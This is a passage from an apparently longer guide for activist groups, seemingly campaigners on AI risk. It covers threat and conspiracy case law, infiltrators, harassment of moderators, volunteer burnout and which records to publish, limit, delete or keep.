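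A jury awarded the doctors and clinics $107 million. In the Ninth Circuit's *Planned Parenthood v. American Coalition of Activists Advocates For Life* (2001), three judges set the award aside because they thought the group had exposed the doctors to violence by strangers without threatening to harm them itself. In *Planned Parenthood v. American Coalition of Life Activists* (2002), a larger panel of the same court disagreed by six votes to five, though it sent the punitive damages back for review. The majority asked whether a reasonable person would foresee that the doctors would take the posters as a serious expression of intent to hurt them, and concluded that, after three murders, a reasonable person would. The group could lawfully have praised violence in general, but it had singled out individuals who knew what had happened to the others.

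Under this ruling, events elsewhere can turn a page into a threat. A list of AI executives' home addresses might have seemed merely intrusive in 2023. In April 2026, prosecutors said the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home was carrying such a list, and since then anyone named on one has had reason to be afraid. A court might not treat such a list as a threat, because one firebombing is very different from three murders. But a group can protest without home addresses, using the address of a company's office and the names of the people who made a decision.

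The American branch of Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), the campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, relied on disclaimers. The group posted the home addresses of people connected with the company on its website, where an insurance executive in Dallas found her children's names and school. It also published admiring bulletins about vandalism there, usually with a note that the group had nothing to do with the anonymous activists responsible. On the first Monday of each month, it urged supporters to jam companies' websites, phones and fax machines, which it acknowledged was illegal. Such attacks crashed Huntingdon's computers twice and cost the company $400,000 in lost business.

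In *United States of America v. Darius Fullmer* (2009), the Third Circuit upheld the convictions of the organisation and six activists, but found that the constitutional right to free speech protected some of the material on the site. It protected reports of past crimes, and even a reposted list of 20 "terror tactics", because these did not urge anyone to break the law immediately. It also protected organising demonstrations outside people's homes within the limits set by injunctions. It did not protect posts that gave supporters a time and the software for an illegal online attack. The judges also found true threats in the campaign's use of past attacks to frighten new targets, including placards that showed an executive's injuries after a beating.

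The disclaimers failed because the evidence suggested that the leaders controlled the campaign. Protests against a company stopped once it confirmed in writing that it had dropped Huntingdon. One defendant, Joshua Harper, had not acted illegally himself, and the Third Circuit said that punishing him just for his political speeches would be unconstitutional. But the jury could use those speeches as evidence that he had joined the conspiracy, and he and the others went to prison for between one and six years. A group therefore gains nothing by stating that it doesn't organise illegal activity if it also publishes a timetable for that activity.

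### Threats by individual members

Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a Colorado singer he had never met. Whenever she blocked him, he opened another account. Some messages suggested that he was watching her, and one told her to die. She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. A jury convicted him under a Colorado rule that depended only on whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening.

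In 2023 the US Supreme Court set aside the judgment in *Counterman v. Colorado*, holding that prosecutors in threat cases must prove the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see his words as threatening violence. The standard for incitement is higher, because the speaker must have intended to produce imminent disorder. Recklessness is also enough in English law, where the Online Safety Act 2023 makes it a crime to send a threat of death or serious harm while reckless about whether someone will fear that it will be carried out.

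A member who makes one clumsy joke is now less likely to face conviction in the United States. But if a moderator tells them that the joke frightened someone and they post another like it, they will struggle to argue that they didn't know it could cause fear. A warning can help the joker as well as the target. The group's rules should still be stricter than the criminal law, because if moderators waited until prosecutors could prove recklessness, the target would be frightened for much longer than necessary.

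### The Just Stop Oil planning call

On 2 November 2022, Roger Hallam and four other Just Stop Oil activists joined a Zoom call about the coming protest on the M25 motorway. An undercover reporter from *The Sun* also joined, and a recording reached the police. Hallam said that people on evenly spaced gantries could fill the whole motorway with cars and back up the roads leading to it. He said the aim was disruption on a scale that would "force this Government to respond". The protests began five days later and delayed more than 700,000 vehicles.

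The recording gave prosecutors evidence of what the activists had agreed and how much disruption they wanted. The trial judge called three of them key organisers partly because, on the call, they had described their own earlier protests to inspire others. A speaker had also mentioned a High Court injunction against the protests, so nobody on the call could claim not to know about it. In July 2024 the judge sentenced Hallam to five years in prison and the others to four years each for conspiracy to cause a public nuisance.

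Sixteen Just Stop Oil activists from four cases appealed their sentences together. According to the Court of Appeal's *R v Hallam and Others Press Summary* (2025), the judges cut Hallam's sentence to four years, Daniel Shaw's and Louise Lancaster's to three years each, and Lucia Whittaker de Abreu's and Cressida Gethin's to 30 months each. They also took two months off the sentence of a woman who had climbed a gantry. They dismissed the other ten appeals, including those of two people who had thrown soup over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*.

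The Court of Appeal gave its reasons in *Julian Roger Hallam & Ors v R*. It found that the trial judge had wrongly given no weight to the activists' conscientious motives and had made no allowance for the age of Gethin, who was 20 at the time. It also ruled that trespassers keep some of their rights to free expression and assembly, though much weaker ones. The judges described the soup-throwing as shocking but not violent. They considered the M25 protest peaceful only in the sense that nobody used violence, because it aimed to compel the government rather than persuade it. In October 2025, the UK Supreme Court refused 11 of the activists permission to appeal further (*R v Hallam and others*, 2025).

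Organisers should assume that a jury may one day hear any call that strangers can join. An honest invitation would state the call's purpose and the possible sentences, so that people who only want to learn about a campaign do not unknowingly join a call to plan a crime. Volunteers may also have outdated ideas of the risk. Whittaker de Abreu's three earlier convictions for obstruction, for example, had led only to fines.

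A more recent ruling favoured the protesters. In 2022 six Animal Rising activists chained and glued themselves across the private road to a dairy for about four hours. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Weekly Round Up* (2026) reports that the justices acquitted all six in July 2026, ruling that staff and suppliers who enter private premises are not exercising a right that belongs to the general public. The UK Supreme Court's *R v McCafferty and others* (2026) narrows the 2022 offence of public nuisance. The ruling would not have helped the people on the M25, because everyone has a right to use a public highway. Prosecutors can still charge people who block a private entrance with other offences, such as aggravated trespass.

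Membership alone can become a crime if a government bans a group as terrorist. Britain banned Palestine Action in July 2025, and police have since arrested more than 2,000 people, mostly for holding signs supporting the group. Garden Court Chambers' *Supreme Court grants permission to appeal Palestine Action terrorism proscription* (2026) reports that judges found the ban unlawful in February 2026, the Court of Appeal overturned their ruling in June, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. While such a ban lasts, moderators in Britain cannot treat a post inviting support for the group as ordinary opinion, because its writer may be committing an offence.

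### Infiltrators

From 1956 to 1971, the FBI ran a secret programme called COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", against groups that its leaders considered subversive. In 1964 the bureau sent Martin Luther King Jr. an anonymous letter with recordings from his hotel rooms, and King understood the letter as an attempt to make him kill himself. An accountant on his staff reported to the bureau. In a 1967 memo, the FBI ordered agents to "expose, disrupt, misdirect, discredit, or otherwise neutralize" Black nationalist organisations, and it counted King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference among them. The public learned of the programme only after activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in 1971 and sent its files to newspapers.

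Agents also spread rumours that loyal activists were informers. In 1968 the FBI planned to convince Stokely Carmichael's colleagues that he worked for the CIA. An organiser who publicly accuses someone of spying may therefore hurt an innocent person and start the kind of quarrel an infiltrator would want.

In Britain, a public inquiry set up in 2015 is examining two police units that sent about 140 officers into more than 1,000 political groups over four decades. Some officers used the identities of dead children. Several deceived women into long sexual relationships, and at least one fathered a child. The inquiry's first report, published in 2023, concluded that the older unit's results up to 1982 did not justify its methods.

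Mark Kennedy, a police officer who spent seven years undercover among environmental activists, was one of 114 people arrested in 2009 over a plan to occupy the Ratcliffe-on-Soar power station. His secret recordings of a meeting supported the activists' defence, but their lawyers never received them. In 2011 the Court of Appeal quashed 20 convictions and suggested that Kennedy had arguably acted as an agent provocateur, an infiltrator who urges others to commit crimes.

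Companies have used infiltrators too. In 1988 a man working for a security firm hired by the US Surgical Corporation befriended Fran Trutt, an animal rights activist, and drove her with a bomb to US Surgical's headquarters in Connecticut, where police were waiting. Trutt had agreed to plant the bomb, and she went to prison despite his part in the plot. American defendants who claim entrapment usually lose if prosecutors can show that they were already inclined to commit the crime.

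Members can apply a nonviolence rule without knowing who a provocateur really is. If someone suggests an attack, members should refuse, write down what the person said and tell the safety contact, whether they suspect a police officer, a corporate spy or a sincere extremist. Members of a mosque in Irvine, California, did much the same in 2007 when a newcomer talked about violence. They reported him to the FBI and obtained a restraining order. He turned out to be an FBI informer, but they did not have to prove that to keep him out.

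Screening offers limited protection against infiltrators. Mark Kennedy, an undercover British police officer, could have met almost any requirement to work alongside other activists for months, and many of them would have vouched for him. A group has less to fear from a spy if it plans nothing it would be ashamed of, but the women whom British officers deceived into relationships still suffered great harm. A group that discovers an infiltrator should first look after the people who were close to that person, then deal with any leaked plans.

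News reports in September 2026 described Anthropic as tracking anti-AI activism. After the attack on Altman's home and repeated blockades of company offices, AI companies' security staff have good reason to read public posts for signs of danger. Joining a private organising channel under a false name, or keeping files on peaceful critics, would be much harder to justify. Campaigners can ask a company which sources it uses, how long it keeps the information and whether it passes names to the police. In Britain and the European Union, people can also request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. An open group should tell newcomers that companies, reporters and the police may be reading its server.

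### Harassment and sabotage

The false bookings that spoiled some of 40 Days for Life's vigil calendars were part of a wider sabotage campaign that an abortion-rights activist ran on social media. She also encouraged people to fill the group's online shopping baskets with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of goods. The campaign published local leaders' names and contact details and urged people to make malicious calls and send abusive texts. According to the group, a court ordered the activist and those acting for her to stop.

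Even a successful injunction can't recover the hours already lost when people book slots and don't turn up. A group can ask people to confirm bookings by phone, limit newcomers to one or two slots until they have turned up once, and keep a list of regulars who can fill gaps. These checks put off a few genuine volunteers, so they make more sense for a vigil or a meeting with a legislator, where absences do real damage, than for a march. Leaders can protect themselves by using a shared phone number and an email address for their role, and by removing their home address from old posts and petitions.

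If someone publishes a leader's private details, a friend can take over the leader's phone for a few days and save the messages so the leader doesn't have to read them. The group should report threats to the police and ask the platform to remove the address. It should also remind its own members of the rule against publishing private information, because some of them will want to retaliate.

In 2021 the Pew Research Center found that 41% of American adults had experienced online harassment, and about half of them blamed it on their political views. Moderators are obvious targets because they deal with angry people and everyone can see who bans whom. A banned user may return under new names, make false complaints to get a moderator's account closed, or make a fake emergency call to send armed police to a moderator's home.

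A personal signature on messages about violence helps when a moderator is talking to a frightened member, but it does not have to be a legal name. A consistent first name or pseudonym is enough, on an account with no links to family photographs or an employer. The team can announce bans collectively. Moderators who receive threats can warn the local police that someone might make a false emergency call about their address.

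Moderators can suffer as much distress from colleagues as from strangers. In a 2022 survey of volunteers who had quit moderating Facebook groups and Reddit forums, Angela Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues linked psychological distress to conflicts with other moderators, harmful behaviour by team leaders and lack of time. A group that buys better filters may still lose its moderators if a bullying administrator runs the team.

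### Despair and burnout

Campaigners who expect a catastrophe often become hopeless or exhausted, and they deserve help whether or not anyone thinks they might become dangerous. The best survey evidence is about climate change. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues asked 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries how they felt about it. More than half thought humanity was doomed, and over 45% said their feelings affected their daily lives. Nobody has measured despair among AI campaigners on that scale, but people who expect the danger within a few years probably feel it at least as strongly.

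Working with others may help. In a 2022 study of 284 American students, Sarah Schwartz and colleagues found that climate anxiety was linked to symptoms of depression, but less strongly among students who took part in collective action. Individual steps, such as recycling, made no such difference. The study measured everyone only once, so students with milder symptoms may just have had more energy to take part. Clinical trials give firmer evidence that activity helps in general. A 2014 review by David Ekers and colleagues combined 26 trials of behavioural activation, a treatment in which depressed people plan and do rewarding activities. Patients improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than people in the comparison groups, a fairly large effect. The activities in those trials were often everyday pleasures, though, so a depressed volunteer may need time with a friend more than additional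 campaign work.

Campaigning itself can also cause burnout. In a study published in 2019, Paul Gorski and colleagues interviewed American animal rights activists who had burned out. Some described the strain of constantly thinking about suffering, while others described infighting and fellow activists who expected endless self-sacrifice. Advising members to rest does little good if their group admires people for never resting.

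Research on paid workers suggests that groups should change the work as well as help the individual. In a 2010 review of 25 burnout programmes, Wendy Awa and colleagues found that training individuals, for example in relaxation or coping, reduced burnout for six months or less, while programmes that also changed working conditions had effects lasting a year or more. A protest group can shorten shifts, cancel meetings that achieve nothing and give every important job to two people.

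An organiser who takes work away from a tired volunteer should be careful not to take away their friends as well:

"You've been on every call this month, so I'd like Ana to handle the press list until June. It isn't a punishment, and the job is yours if you want it back. Are you still coming to dinner on Thursday?"

Brief contact may help even when someone has withdrawn. Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom studied 843 people who had been in hospital for depression or suicidal feelings and had refused further treatment. They sent a random half short, friendly letters over five years, and fewer people in that half died by suicide in the first two years than in the other half. Later trials of similar contact have had mixed results, but sending a message every few weeks takes very little effort.

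Groups that warn of extinction also have to be careful about what their members give up. Someone who expects the world to end soon may see no point in finishing a degree, saving money or seeing friends who don't share the worry. They will need all of these if the forecast is wrong, and even if it is right, they will be lonelier and poorer in the meantime. Organisers should not praise people for giving up their jobs, and should be wary of letting a volunteer depend on the movement for housing, income and company at the same time. Someone who has stopped sleeping or eating properly, or who talks about suicide, needs a doctor or a crisis line, and fellow volunteers can offer to sit with them while they call.

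### What to publish, limit, delete and keep

The NAACP's dispute with Alabama in the 1950s is a useful model for handling records. The state demanded the organisation's papers, and the NAACP handed over everything except its list of members, so officials could see what it was doing without learning who its ordinary members were. Justice Harlan wrote for a unanimous US Supreme Court in *National Association for the Advancement of Colored People v. State of Alabama* that disclosing the names would probably substantially restrain members' freedom of association. Members whose names had come out before had lost their jobs and faced threats.

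A group that works mostly online could sort its records in a similar way.

| Material | What to do with it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, funding, leaders' roles and decisions about protests | Publish | Outsiders can check what the group stands for. |
| Members' real names, home addresses, employers and health | Limit to the few people who need them | A leak could cost someone a job or bring a stranger to their door. |
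| Marshals' phone numbers and speakers' travel plans | Limit until the event is over, then delete | Opponents could use them to disrupt the event. |
| Old sign-up sheets and routine messages | Delete on a fixed schedule | Nobody can steal or demand what no longer exists. |
| Anything that might concern a threat, a crime or a lawsuit | Keep, copy and restrict access | Destroying it may be a crime, and it may clear someone. |

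Under American federal law, anyone who destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not started. In England, destroying evidence can amount to perverting the course of justice. A fixed deletion schedule is normally lawful, but organisers have to suspend it and turn off disappearing messages as soon as they think an investigation or lawsuit is likely. PauseAI's moderators realised this only after one of them had begun erasing the April suspect's messages.

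Deleting messages can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Kennedy's recordings helped overturn the power station convictions because they captured what the activists actually said. If a stranger proposes an attack in a group's channel and members tell him to stop, the full conversation is their best evidence that they refused.

A group can easily justify keeping ordinary members' information private, but hiding its plans can count against it. The SHAC campaigners' website recommended encryption software and told supporters to burn sensitive papers. Investigators found the same software, which could also erase data, on eight of the nine computers at the house that served as the campaigners' headquarters. The Third Circuit treated the use of such programs to hide evidence as a sign that the campaigners knew they risked prosecution. Encrypted messaging has since become common, and a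 group has good reason to use it to discuss members' medical problems or share a stalking victim's new address. It should write those reasons down and never publish advice on how to avoid being traced during an illegal act.

Small private teams are harder to infiltrate than actions that recruit through public calls, but they can make serious mistakes that nobody outside notices, as Extinction Rebellion found at Canning Town. Even a group that plans civil disobedience can share most of its thinking with its members and keep only details such as the exact time private. It should never hide a plan to avoid members' objections.

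Members also need to know what to do if the police call about someone else's crime. They may ask for a lawyer before answering questions, and the group can give everyone a lawyer's phone number. Anyone with information about a danger to someone's life should report it at once, with the lawyer's help if there is time. Members should not guess or distort the truth to protect the group, because lying to an American federal agent about something important to an investigation is a crime even when the person is not under oath.
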